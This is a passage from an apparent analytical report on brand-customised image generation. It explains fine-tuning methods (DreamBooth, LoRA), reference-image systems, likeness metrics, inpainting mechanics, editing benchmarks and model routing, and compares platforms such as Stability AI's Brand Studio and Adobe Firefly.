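Buyers cannot tell from feature lists which product makes the best images. If two platforms send the same prompt and reference image to the same version of Nano Banana, the images should be similar in quality. A platform can do better only by adding something, such as a custom model, a well-designed workflow or a better choice of model for the task. Neither Adobe's nor Stability AI's guidance on custom models gives a success rate. Adobe shows users a score and recommends at least 85, but the score appears before training starts, so it cannot measure the quality of the finished model's images.

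Image quality also has a large effect on cost, because people have to check the results. Suppose a designer costs the sock company $40 an hour and needs three minutes to check a picture against the real sock. Each check then costs $2, about 20 times what Adobe charges to generate the image. If half the pictures are good enough, the company has to check 400 to get 200, which costs $800. If nine in ten are good enough, it has to check about 222, which costs $444. The $356 difference is more than the price of seven months of Core.

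To find out which case applies, the sock company could give each supplier the same photographs and 20 briefs, then have someone who does not know which product made each picture count the usable ones. Testing Firefly this way would cost a subscription and some credits, but to test Brand Studio, the company would first have to persuade Stability AI to include a trial of Brand ID models in the negotiations.

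## Experiments on training an image model to a brand

Researchers have published many experiments on training an image model with a few pictures of a product or a style. They tested the general technique, not Brand Studio, and Stability AI's method may differ. The closest link between these experiments and Brand Studio is LoRA, which the company's terms mention.

### What happens during fine-tuning

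Fine-tuning repeats the noise-estimating exercise from the model's original training, this time with the customer's photographs of the sock. Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025), in *T-LoRA*, write the quantity that training should make as small as possible like this:

average of ‖ε − ε̂(*z*, *t*, *p*)‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. The model bases its estimate on *z*, the noisy picture in compressed form, *t*, the amount of noise, and *p*, the caption as a list of numbers. The double bars and the square mean that the program adds up the squared differences between the real and estimated noise. A model that has adapted to the sock's two white stripes can estimate the noise in these photographs better, so training adjusts the parameters to fit the stripes.

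The formula counts errors in every part of the picture equally and has no special term for stripes or logos, so a bent letter in a small logo adds very little to the total. This may be one reason fine-tuned models often get the general look of a product right before the details a brand manager would check first.

**DreamBooth**, which Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) developed at Google Research and Boston University, ties the subject to a rare word. The training captions all read "a [V] sock", where [V] is a short string of characters that has almost no prior meaning in the model. An ordinary word such as "special" works less well because the model first has to separate the word from its old meaning. The caption includes "sock" so that the model can use what it already encodes about socks, such as how they fold at the ankle.

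Training on so few pictures has two side effects. The model may gradually lose the ability to draw other socks, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift, and it may repeat the poses and camera angles of the training photographs. DreamBooth counters both with a second term. Before training starts, the original model generates about 1,000 pictures for the prompt "a sock", and the program then trains on these alongside the photographs:

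loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(*z*, *t*, "a [V] sock")‖² + λ × average of ‖ε′ − ε̂(*z*′, *t*′, "a sock")‖²

In the first term, *z* comes from a photograph of the customer's sock. In the second, *z*′ comes from a generated picture of an ordinary sock, with its own noise ε′. λ sets the weight of the second term, and Ruiz and colleagues used 1. Their model estimates the clean picture instead of the noise, but either can be calculated from the other. They needed three to five photographs, about 1,000 training steps and five minutes on one high-end NVIDIA processor.

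The second term often makes the subject itself less consistent, according to *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). A brand would have to choose between a model that reproduces its sock more closely and one that keeps more of its general ability.

**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, concerns a different question, namely which parameters the training changes. It can therefore be combined with DreamBooth's captions and its second term. The method comes from research on language models, where *LoRA* (2021) presented it as a way to avoid storing a complete new copy of a huge model for every task. Most of a model's parameters sit in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

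*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *n* rows and *m* columns, *B* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *m* columns, where *r*, called the rank, is small. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but the program only has to train *r* × (*n* + *m*) numbers. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes *B*.

A matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has 4,194,304 entries. At rank 16, *B* and *A* have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, which is 1.6 per cent of the original. A company could keep one large base model and a collection of small add-ons, for instance one for the sock and one for the autumn style.

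### Supplying reference images instead

An image encoder turns the reference image, here the photograph of the sock, into a list of numbers. The model uses these together with the numbers from the prompt each time it estimates the noise. In many current models, a mechanism called attention lets each region of the new picture draw on the parts of the reference that seem most relevant to it. *CRAFT* (2026) attributes its gains in likeness to training that concentrates this attention on the region where the subject appears.

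Such a system needs to be trained only once, on a large number of subjects. After that, the customer only uploads a photograph, whereas fine-tuning typically takes minutes for each subject, according to *SwiftPie* (2026). Gnibus gives a "matter of weeks" for Brand Style, but most of that time presumably goes into choosing pictures, comparing versions and building the workflow.

References are quicker to set up, but they specify less. One photograph shows one side of the sock, so the model has to make up the other side, possibly differently each time. The model may also follow the reference too loosely or too closely. Duan and Chen (2026), in *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward*, call the second problem semantic leakage. For example, a user supplies a picture of a cat to show a drawing style and asks for a dog, and the dog comes out looking like a cat.

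Duan and Chen, who work at Alibaba, also built i2L, a system that predicts the numbers for a LoRA from one or more reference images in a single step, with no training for the individual style. The customer gets an add-on it can store and reuse, and creating it is almost as quick as using a reference image. Training the predictor took about seven days on eight processors for each base model, but that has to be done only once for all customers.

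### How researchers measure likeness

Most papers measure likeness with two models, CLIP and DINO, which each turn a picture into a list of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity between the list for the generated picture and the list for a real photograph, which is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Researchers call the results CLIP-I and DINO scores. A third score, CLIP-T, compares the generated picture with the prompt.

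In the test by Ruiz and colleagues, which used 30 subjects, even real photographs of the same subject scored only 0.885 on CLIP-I. DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion scored 0.803, and Textual Inversion, an older method that learns a new word but leaves the model unchanged, scored 0.780. Despite the small gap in scores, when people judged which method's pictures looked more like the subject, they chose DreamBooth 68 per cent of the time and Textual Inversion 22 per cent.

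*Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious problem. It tested whether a generated picture of a particular zebra could be used to find real photographs of that zebra in a collection showing ten similar zebras, with ten photographs of each. The search used MiewID, a model that specialises in recognising individual animals. A generated picture scores well if photographs of the right zebra come first in the results. The score, mean average precision, is 1 for a perfect order and would be about 0.14 for a random one.

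IP-Adapter-Plus, which works from reference images, had the highest CLIP-I and DINO scores of all seven systems on zebras, at 0.936 and 0.892. A GPT-based judge also rated it best. But its search score was 0.166, barely better than chance, because it drew a zebra in a setting much like the reference but with the wrong stripes. DreamBooth had lower similarity scores but a search score of 0.406. This is worrying for a company that sells striped socks, because the usual measures would rank the wrong system first.

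Similarity scores are also easy to inflate. In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) rewarded a model during training for keeping the product similar to the original. The model learned to return the original picture nearly unchanged, without the new setting described in the prompt. The CLIP-I score for the product rose from 0.873 to 0.954, while the rating for aesthetics and following instructions fell from 8.2 to 5.4 out of 10.

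Many standard tests are too easy to reflect what brands need. *FlowFixer* (2026) points out that they mostly use plain subjects such as rubber ducks, plants and cartoon figures. *CommerceGen-Studio* (2026) comes closer, with a product fidelity score that covers shape, materials, colours, packaging text and logos. But its overall score is the average of five such scores, each out of 10, so a picture with a product too inaccurate for any company to print could still get 9 overall, with 5 for fidelity and 10 for everything else.

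A logo detector would not be enough to test brand consistency either. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), which studies how to remove brands from generated pictures, notes that people also recognise a brand by its shapes, such as a car's front grille. A complete test would have to check the shape of the sock as well as the letters at its cuff.

### Products and styles

The same study by Kilrain and colleagues offers the most useful comparison between training and using reference images. They gave each system photographs of particular animals, car models and bird species, then scored the results with the search test, using a specialist recognition model for each group. Of the seven systems, only DreamBooth needed fine-tuning. The table shows five rows from their results. The animal scores are averaged over five species and the bird scores over three groups.

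| | Method | Individual animals | Car models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DreamBooth | Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| FLUX Kontext | Reference image | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | Reference image | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| OminiControl | Reference image | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Fine-tuning did best on individual animals and cars. It lost to IP-Adapter-Plus on birds, perhaps because the base models' training data already included many pictures of these species, so the models needed little extra information to draw them. A new sock is more like the individual animals than the birds, since the base model's training pictures cannot have included it. The systems use different base models, with DreamBooth running on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so the table does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

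All the systems remain well below the real photographs on animals. These scores do not translate into a share of usable pictures, though.

Duan and Chen compared i2L with eight other systems on style, using 1,000 test cases with four reference images each. The best version of i2L scored 25.6 for matching a written description of the style, against 23.0 for MegaStyle-FLUX, a strong competitor that also works from references. IP-Adapter scored 23.8 on the same measure but only 6.7 for matching the prompt, compared with 33.6 for i2L, because it largely copied the reference images instead of following the prompt.

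These results favour storing a style in the model's parameters over supplying it as a reference. They are weaker evidence for training a model for each brand, because Duan and Chen did not include a conventionally trained LoRA in the comparison. Some of i2L's lead may also come from newer base models. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) reports that StyleForge, a method that conveys the style through text, can compete with i2L while keeping the speed of a fast model. It supports this comparison only with example pictures, so it is hard to say how often StyleForge would match i2L.

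### Exact colours, lettering and counting

Designers usually specify a brand colour with a hex code, such as #FF5733 for an orange. Many image models cannot use these codes. *NumColor* (2026) attributes this to the text encoder, which breaks the code into fragments that have no meaning on their own. The researchers added a component that recognises colour codes and 6,707 learned entries that link colours to the numbers the encoder uses. This made colours four to nine times as accurate across five models.

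*Paint-Anything* (2026) takes a simpler approach and leaves the hex code in the prompt as ordinary text. Newer image models use a language model as their text encoder, and even a small language model can associate a hex code with roughly the right colour. The researchers trained FLUX.2-4B, a compact image model, on pairs of codes and pictures, including squares of a single colour. The model's colour accuracy score rose by 85 per cent when generating pictures and 28 per cent when editing them.

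Neither method uses a brand's own pictures. A platform could train a model once to match hex codes, and every customer would benefit, so the need for exact colours is a weak reason for a custom model. A hex code also doesn't determine how the colour should look in a picture, because that depends on the lighting. In warm evening light, a purple sock looks redder than the purple in the brand guidelines, so a test that compares the sock with the hex code would penalise a realistic picture.

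Lettering is a harder test, and general models have had uneven results on it. Khanna and colleagues took pictures of 174 made-up products, each with 5 to 12 words on it, and had models place each product in five new scenes. Software then read the words in the 870 results. For each word, it divided the number of wrong letters by the length of the correct word, then added up these error rates for each picture. A score of 1 could mean one completely wrong word, or four words with a quarter of their letters wrong.

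| | Average lettering error per picture |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1.19 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.07 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit after training | 0.21 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.15 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext after training | 0.12 |

The training used a LoRA of rank 64, first with about 87,000 examples and then with rewards for correct text and an accurate description of the product. It covered many invented brands, so the model learned the general skill of leaving a product unchanged. The training cut the Qwen model's errors by about four fifths but had little effect on FLUX.1 Kontext, because that model made few errors to begin with.

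The measure counts only words that the software found in the picture, so a model might drop a word entirely without penalty. GPT-Image-1 also created the products, so the test contains no real packaging with its creases, reflections and tiny legal text.

Newer general models still make mistakes with exact requirements when given only a written prompt. *LEVI* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on 1,375 tasks, such as writing an exact sequence of letters on a sign or drawing exactly five stars. A picture passed only if it met every requirement. The best model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, passed 58.7 per cent of all tasks and 48.5 per cent of those involving quantities, which call for the kind of skill needed to draw a sock with exactly two stripes.

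Those rates probably overstate the difficulty of ordinary work, since Ma and colleagues removed some tasks that were easy for most models. Another AI model judged the results, and they have not measured how often people would agree with it. The models also worked without reference images. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) reports that campaign prompts with reference images met their requirements more often than prompts that only described the brand in words, and it recommends requiring references for such work.

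### How many pictures training needs

Recommendations for the number of training images vary widely. Ruiz and colleagues used three to five photographs of an object, *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) mentions 10 to 20 pictures for a style or subject, Adobe asks for 10 to 30, and Gnibus suggests 20 to 100. The low figures come from experiments with one object, whereas a brand's visual style has to work for many different scenes.

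Soboleva and colleagues tested the effect of extra pictures by training LoRAs on one, two or three photographs of each of 25 subjects, including pets, toys and household objects. Likeness to the subject hardly changed (0.901, 0.900 and 0.902), but the match with the prompt improved from 0.232 to 0.245 and then 0.251. With a single photograph, the model cannot distinguish the object from its surroundings, so it tends to reproduce both. A second photograph with a different background helps to separate them. If this also holds for larger sets, 100 pictures of the sock on the same white table would be less useful than 20 in different places.

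The rank of the LoRA matters too. In the single-photograph tests, raising it from 4 to 64 increased likeness from 0.890 to 0.901 but reduced the match with the prompt from 0.250 to 0.232. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) found the same trade-off. At low rank, the models often left out distinctive features or got colours and textures wrong, while at high rank they drew the subject reliably but the scene around it matched the prompt less closely. The sock company would have to choose between a less accurate sock and a background that looks more like the photographer's studio than the railway platform it asked for.

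The quality of the training pictures also matters. A company with few photographs might train on generated images, which *ReGain* (2026) found reduced likeness on every measure in all four settings it tested. The resulting pictures had oversaturated colours and harsh contrast. A correction during generation recovered more than half of the lost likeness on an early version of Stable Diffusion and between a fifth and a half on newer ones.

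Generated pictures can help in other circumstances. In *Preserving Product Fidelity in Large Scale Image Recontextualization with Diffusion Models*, Malhi, Dutta and colleagues (2025) use video generation and inpainting to create additional views from real product photographs. They report better quality and more variety. A plausible explanation for the difference is that their method relies on real photographs, while a model trained only on its own kind of output inherits that output's faults.

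### Memorised photographs and mixed-up products

A model that trains for too long can start to reproduce its training pictures. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on sets of up to 8,192 images. The number of training steps before memorisation began grew in proportion to the number of images. If the same rule applied to much smaller sets, a brand with 100 pictures could train five times as long as one with 20. The remedy is to save versions of the model during training and stop before copies appear.

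Researchers disagree about how common memorisation is with small training sets. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that with only 10 training images, every fine-tuning method tended to memorise them. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes memorisation in LoRAs as relatively weak under normal conditions, and the researchers had to provoke it by including the same images many times. The first result concerns microscope pictures, which may behave differently from product photographs. The second suggests that duplicates are a risk for brands, whose archives often hold the same shot in several crops and formats, though removing the duplicates before training takes little work.

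Partial copying is more common than complete copying. In one example from Soboleva and colleagues, a flower from the training photograph appeared in a new picture that had nothing to do with flowers. They traced this to the noisiest training steps, where the model must reconstruct almost the whole layout. A model trained only on those steps quickly memorised poses and backgrounds, while one trained only on the least noisy steps followed prompts best but lost the object's shape and fine details.

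Their solution, T-LoRA, uses a lower rank for the noisy steps and a higher one for the rest. At a full rank of 64, it improved the match with the prompt from 0.232 to 0.256, while the likeness score barely changed, from 0.901 to 0.900. However, people found ordinary LoRA more faithful to the object in 61 per cent of comparisons, although they preferred T-LoRA overall in 67 per cent. An advertising team might prefer ordinary LoRA, since it can't use a picture that gets the product slightly wrong.

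Training can also make a product look wrong in the generated images. *CERSA* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on five or six images per subject and reports that both LoRA and full fine-tuning often distorted shapes or failed to keep colours and materials consistent. The paper promotes a competing method and supports it with a score for how well images match the prompt, which gives little indication of how often these errors occur.

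When a picture includes several products, the model may mix up their features. If the sock company wants its purple sock next to a green one with three stripes, the model may give both socks three stripes. Systems that use reference images are prone to this. *PSR* (2025) notes that they do well with one subject but struggle to keep several consistent, especially as the number of references grows. *CopyCat* (2026) reduces confusion between similar subjects with a small LoRA that improves an existing reference system for all users at once. The LoRA worked on all three systems the researchers tried.

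Training a separate model for each product avoids some of this mixing, but then someone has to combine the models, and adding two LoRAs together does not always give a good result. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that a subject LoRA and a style LoRA can be added successfully if both were trained with its method. For a brand with many products and seasonal looks, how well the models combine may matter as much as how accurate each one is.

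### Whether general models make brand training unnecessary

Some evidence supports Gnibus's claim that even improved general models are not enough. In tests by Kilrain and colleagues, fine-tuning gave the best results on individual animals and cars, even though it started from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a fairly small model. *Stencil* (2025) likewise says that fine-tuning the main network tends to reproduce a subject most faithfully, but that it takes a lot of computing power on large models and can erode their general knowledge.

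Fine-tuning has this advantage because it can combine what several photographs show about the product and store it, so every later picture starts from the same information. A system that works from one photograph has to infer whatever that photograph doesn't show.

But DreamBooth's lead over the best reference system was modest and inconsistent. FLUX Kontext beat DreamBooth on cows, by 0.58 to 0.48, and on giraffes, by 0.47 to 0.40. It also matched the prompt slightly better for all five animal species and needed no training. Kilrain and colleagues published their comparison in December 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since then. None of these studies compares a model trained on one brand with GPT Image 2.5 or a recent version of Nano Banana given good reference images.

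The lettering results from Khanna and colleagues are perhaps the strongest argument for scepticism. FLUX.1 Kontext without any extra training made fewer errors than the Qwen model did after training on 87,000 examples, so the choice of base model made more difference than the training. If Stability AI builds Brand ID models on its 2024 Stable Diffusion release, a customer could pay for training and still get worse lettering than from a newer general model given a photograph of the packet. In that case, it would make more sense to insert the product with a separate tool, as Stability AI does, than to train the model on it.

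Training on a brand seems most worthwhile for what a single photograph can't convey, such as a lighting style that has to work in hundreds of scenes or a patterned product that customers will see from every side. It is harder to justify for exact colours and printed words, because one round of general training improves those for all brands. Even for style, i2L suggests that companies may soon get a reusable add-on from a few reference images without running their own training.

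## Tests of image editing, automatic model choice and multi-step production

Even a model trained on a brand will sometimes get details wrong, such as drawing three stripes instead of two. Marketing teams therefore also need ways to repair images, choose a suitable model and complete long production jobs without accumulating errors. Researchers have tested techniques for all three tasks, but not in Brand Studio.

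### Inpainting step by step

Suppose a picture of the railway platform is good except for the sock, and a designer paints a mask over it. White mask pixels mark the area to fill and black ones the area to keep, as Hugging Face's *Inpainting*, a guide to a popular software library, explains. In the simplest method, an ordinary diffusion model fills the area as follows:

1. The program starts from random noise, as it would for a new picture.
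2. The model estimates the noise in the whole picture, given the prompt, and the program removes a little of it.
3. The program takes a copy of the original picture and adds as much noise as the new picture still contains.
4. The program keeps the new content inside the mask and puts the noisy original outside it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

*High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) gives the fourth step as a formula, which in words is:

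mixed picture = *m* × new picture + (1 − *m*) × noisy original

Here *m* is 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 for those outside it. Some papers, including *RePaint* (2022), use *m* for the area to keep, which swaps the two terms.

The model receives the real platform in every round, so it tends to fill the mask with a sock that fits the scene. But the program inserts the original only after the model has made its estimate, so the two parts may not match at the edge. *RePaint* therefore adds some noise back and repeats each round several times to help the new area match its surroundings.

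In the last round, the program adds no noise to the original, so everything outside the mask comes back exactly as it was. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which uses the method to fill gaps in particle detector data, states this explicitly. The match is exact only if the model works directly on pixels, which Stable Diffusion does not do.

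### Why pixels outside the mask can change

Stable Diffusion and many similar models work on a compressed version of the picture. According to *BrushNet* (2024), common image generation libraries use the blending method on this compressed version by default, but this method preserves the area outside the mask poorly.

In *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, Bradbury and Zhong (2025) examined how mask edges lose detail in FLUX, a family of image models from Black Forest Labs. Each cell of the compressed picture corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the program has to shrink the mask to an eighth of its width and height. A mask edge that runs through a block becomes blurred or jagged.

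The second problem is the decoder, which turns the cells back into pixels. It uses many cells to calculate each pixel, so a new cell inside the mask also affects pixels outside it. In a test on pictures 256 pixels wide, 90 per cent of a cell's effect fell within a radius of about 105 pixels. Bradbury and Zhong show backgrounds that changed colour far from the mask. For the sock company, the trouser hem could change slightly even if the designer left it out of the mask.

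The standard remedy is to paste the original back after decoding, using the full-size mask *M*:

final picture = *M* × decoded picture + (1 − *M*) × original picture

Every pixel where *M* is 0 is then identical to the original. PyImageSearch, a programming tutorial site, describes a ready-made function for this. But this may leave a visible seam, because the new area no longer has a slightly altered border to blend into. A reply in the forum thread *Error when passing the "padding_mask_crop" parameter in StableDiffusionInpaintPipeline* recommends blurring the edge of the mask.

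Bradbury and Zhong instead trained a small additional model, DecFormer, to combine the compressed pictures so that the decoded image matches the result of ordinary pasting. It reduced errors around the edges by up to 53 per cent and increased computation by about 3.5 per cent.

Stability AI says in *Inpainting (via API, or Brand Studio)* that the model fills only the masked area and preserves the rest. Neither the company's launch announcement nor its precision editing guide explains whether the software then pastes the original pixels back outside the mask. A customer can check for changes by layering the original and edited images in Photoshop and setting the top layer's blend mode to Difference. Any pixel outside the mask that isn't black has changed.

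### What a guide layer adds

If the designer supplies only a mask and a prompt, the angle of the new sock is largely random. A guide layer, like the one in Precision Inpainting, lets the designer draw the sock's outline. Image tools commonly feed such a drawing to the model with the prompt at every denoising step, so the new object follows the drawn shape from the start.

The knit, the exact purple and the letters in the logo have to come from a reference image or a trained model, because a sketch doesn't show them. The precision editing guide doesn't report how often the result follows the sketch.

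### Why inserting a product is hard

To look convincing in the new image, the sock has to fit the person's foot and match the perspective of the new camera position. It was photographed in a bright studio but has to appear in warm evening light and cast a shadow on the platform, while its stripes and logo stay the same.

Some of these conflict with the way inpainting works. If the program pastes the original image back outside the mask, it also removes any part of the shadow that falls there. *PhysInsert* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods that fill a masked area may adapt the light on the object but struggle to make matching changes in the scene. This supports Stability AI's advice to draw the mask generously.

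Gong and colleagues, most of whom work at the photo app company Meitu, used 3D software to create training material. They rendered each scene with and without an object, so that the two pictures differed only in the object, its shadow and its reflections. Their test has 400 cases from 103 other scenes. The models received one picture of the object and written instructions on where to put it.

| Model | Overlap with the correct area | Likeness to the object | Physical plausibility |
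|---|---|---|---|
| PhysInsert | 56.1% | 0.728 | 3.52 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.3% | 0.702 | 3.48 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 44.1% | 0.679 | 2.94 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 31.9% | 0.675 | 3.17 |

The overlap is the area the inserted object shares with the rendered one, divided by the area the two cover together. A low value can mean the wrong size, angle or position, but an object in a good position can also score low because a written instruction often allows more than one. The likeness score comes from DINO, which can miss wrong stripes. GPT-5.5 rated plausibility, and PhysInsert's lead over Nano Banana Pro there is smaller than the margin of error. PhysInsert was also trained on the same kind of rendered scenes as the test, so its lead in the other columns might be smaller on real photographs.

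Marking the target area with a box instead of describing it raised Nano Banana Pro's overlap only to 52.9 per cent. Errors of scale and angle therefore remain even when a box shows where the object belongs.

*InsertFuse* (2026) reports that competing methods often distort product details or fail to match the scene's perspective. In one example, a watch had to be rotated to fit a wrist, and only InsertFuse did this while preserving the dial and strap. The researchers presumably chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often rivals fail.

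A 3D model of the product can help with the angle but can also introduce errors. *Direct 3D-Aware Object Insertion via Decomposed Visual Proxies* (2026) describes a failure in which software turned a rectangular object into a square 3D model, and the final picture had the wrong proportions. In another case, the 3D model lost much of the text on the product, but the text in the final picture was legible. The system presumably took the lettering from the reference photograph and only the position from the 3D model, which is a sensible approach for packaging.

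### A test with marketing edits

*HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) is the most relevant editing test for Brand Studio's customers. It uses 100 tasks from marketing and design, such as adding a handle to a mug, swapping two drinks together with their captions, or matching the colour of a record's centre to a perfume bottle. Each model attempted every task ten times. Five people judged each result without knowing which model had made it, and the majority decided whether it passed.

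| Model | Passed per attempt | Passed within four attempts | Cost per successful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverflow 2 (beta) | 82.7% | 90.5% | $0.66 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 63.8% | 79.9% | $0.95 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 61.2% | 70.3% | $1.30 |
| FLUX.2 [max] | 45.7% | 63.8% | $1.41 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 45.4% | 57.4% | $1.33 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 34.4% | 59.9% | $1.39 |

Chan and Allen work at Sourceful, which makes Riverflow and created the tasks, so Riverflow's first place needs independent confirmation. The other results are more informative because Sourceful has less reason to favour one competitor over another.

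The costs include about 28 cents per image for a reviewer's time, based on 20 seconds at $50 an hour. Before review, Seedream 4.5 costs 4 cents per image and Nano Banana Pro 13.4 cents, but Seedream is more expensive overall because it needs more attempts and therefore more reviewing.

Nano Banana Pro succeeded within four attempts 79.9 per cent of the time. If every attempt at every task had the same 63.8 per cent chance of success, the figure would have been 98 per cent (1 − 0.362⁴). It was lower because the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. After three failures with the same instruction, a designer should probably change the instruction, the tool or the model instead of trying again.

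These models all date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer versions of most have since appeared, so current pass rates may well be higher.

### How software can choose a model

A router is software that decides which image model handles a request. The simplest kind follows fixed rules, such as sending pictures with a lot of text to one model and outdoor scenes to another. People can read and change these rules, but someone has to sort the requests into types and update the rules when new models appear.

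A learned router predicts how well each model would handle a particular prompt. *Adaptive Routing of Text-to-Image Generation Requests* (2024), which chose between a large model in a data centre and a small local one, found no earlier work on routing for image generation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation*, generalised the idea to any number of models. Their router picks the model with the highest value of:

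predicted quality − λ × cost

The predictor is trained on scored pictures that every model generated for a large set of prompts. One version finds the training prompts most similar to a new prompt and averages each model's scores on them. The parameter λ determines how much cost affects the choice of model.

Suppose model A costs 13 cents per picture and model B costs 4 cents. With λ set to 0.005, each cent of cost subtracts 0.005 from a model's score. For a plain beach, the predicted quality is 0.90 for A and 0.86 for B. Subtracting the cost leaves A with 0.835 and B with 0.84, so the router picks B. For a packet covered in text, B's predicted quality drops to 0.60 and the router picks A. If λ were 0, it would pick A both times.

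Li and colleagues tested their router with nine options, including small fast models and Stable Diffusion XL with different numbers of denoising steps. The router achieved higher average quality than any single option. It could also match the quality of Stable Diffusion XL with 100 steps, the option that needs the most computation, while using a fraction as much.

*OctoT2I* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a router that learns from its own trials instead of human labels. It sends "a photo of a snowboard" to a fast model and a request for five hamburgers to a stronger one. Another model checks each picture, and the router can try again.

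Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, asked how much of this success comes from choosing between models and how much from trying again. They used the strongest of OctoT2I's five models to generate up to four pictures per request, stopping when the same checker accepted one. On GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions, this method got 96.2 per cent right, compared with 96 per cent for OctoT2I. It generated an average of 1.26 pictures per request.

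Always choosing the best model for each prompt would have added an estimated 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points to the strongest model's accuracy when generating a single picture. Another test compared the same model with three versions of Stable Diffusion. When the strongest model failed, a second attempt with it succeeded 43 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for the best alternative. The prompts it failed on were usually hard for the other models too.

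OctoT2I used about 40 per cent as much computing as the repeated attempts, although the two measurements come from different hardware. A fixed table that assigned a sequence of models to each type of task was less efficient, reaching only 93 per cent accuracy with the same amount of computing as OctoT2I.

These results make it less likely that Curated Model Routing will produce better pictures for a customer who already knows which model is strongest. They support using it to save credits, if Stability AI passes the savings on. But GenEval uses short, simple prompts, and none of these tests measures whether a logo or product is accurate. Models may differ more in that accuracy, as their uneven results with packaging text suggest.

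### Where the models in Brand Studio rank

Stability AI does not give version numbers for Stable Diffusion, Nano Banana or Seedream in its announcement. Independent rankings show a large gap between Stable Diffusion and the other two.

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* compares 165 models, including releases up to September 2026. Its *Image Editing Leaderboard* covers 79. Voters see two results for the same request, without knowing which models made them, and choose the one they prefer. Arena (2026), which runs a similar comparison, ranked 88 models for art images on 29 November. The table shows the highest-placed version of each model.

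| | Generation (165 models) | Editing (79 models) | Art images (88 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 6th (version 2) | 8th (version 2) | 13th (version 2.1) |
| Seedream | 15th (version 5.0 Pro) | 11th (version 5.0 Pro) | 9th (version 5.5) |
| Stable Diffusion | 130th (version 3.5 Large) | Not listed | 83rd (version 3.5 Large) |

In the generation ranking, Nano Banana 2 has 1,124 points and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 839. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer Nano Banana 2 in about 84 per cent of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis lists similar prices for the two models, $67 per 1,000 images for Nano Banana 2 and $65 for Stable Diffusion, though Stability AI presumably pays less to run its own model.

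These rankings measure general appeal, and voters do not check a picture against a real product. They also cover only the standard models, so a version of Stable Diffusion trained on the sock could still draw that sock better than Nano Banana does. But Stable Diffusion is much weaker at everything else, such as faces and scenery, and the training would have to make up for that. Newer open models would be a better starting point. The highest-ranked, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, is 18th in the generation ranking.

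### Switching models and losing them

Routing may make a campaign less consistent. Image models differ in contrast, skin texture and lighting. If Nano Banana makes 120 of the 200 autumn pictures and Seedream makes the other 80, each picture may look good while the set looks like the work of two photographers. Router tests score each picture separately, so they would not detect the inconsistency.

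Scoring pictures one at a time can also hide a lack of variety. *DAK-UCB* (2026), which studies routers that learn from earlier results, warns that pictures can each match their prompts well and still be too similar as a group. The sock company, for example, wants its sock to look the same in every picture but wants the beach to vary.

Another risk is that outside models disappear, as several have on Adobe's comparable platform. Adobe's apps began removing the original Nano Banana on 10 September 2026, about 13 months after its release, and Adobe says Google was withdrawing the model from 2 October. Adobe also lists retirement dates of 11 June for Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4, 28 May for the Ideogram model and 23 October for a GPT Image model. Its reasons for removing models include low use, quality concerns, expired contracts and ended supplier support.

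A model's successor may be better overall, as Nano Banana 2 is in the rankings, but produce a different look. A saved seed will not reproduce an old picture in a new model. Newer versions are also not always better for marketing work. In Chan and Allen's test, Seedream 4.5 passed 34.4 per cent of attempts, while the older Seedream 4.0 passed 35.6 per cent.

Brand Studio's users can manage much of this. They can switch routing off and make a whole campaign with one model, and a reviewer can compare finished pictures side by side before approving them. If the supplier announces that it is retiring a model, the team can run 20 old briefs through the replacement and look for differences. But the supplier can still withdraw a model that the team has chosen. A brand that needs the same model for years would have to run one with open weights, or negotiate a guarantee for its Brand ID model.

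### How errors add up over several steps

Suppose a website banner takes five steps: generating the platform, inserting the sock, correcting the shadow, extending the picture and upscaling it. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five succeed 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so about 118 out of 200 banners would be usable.

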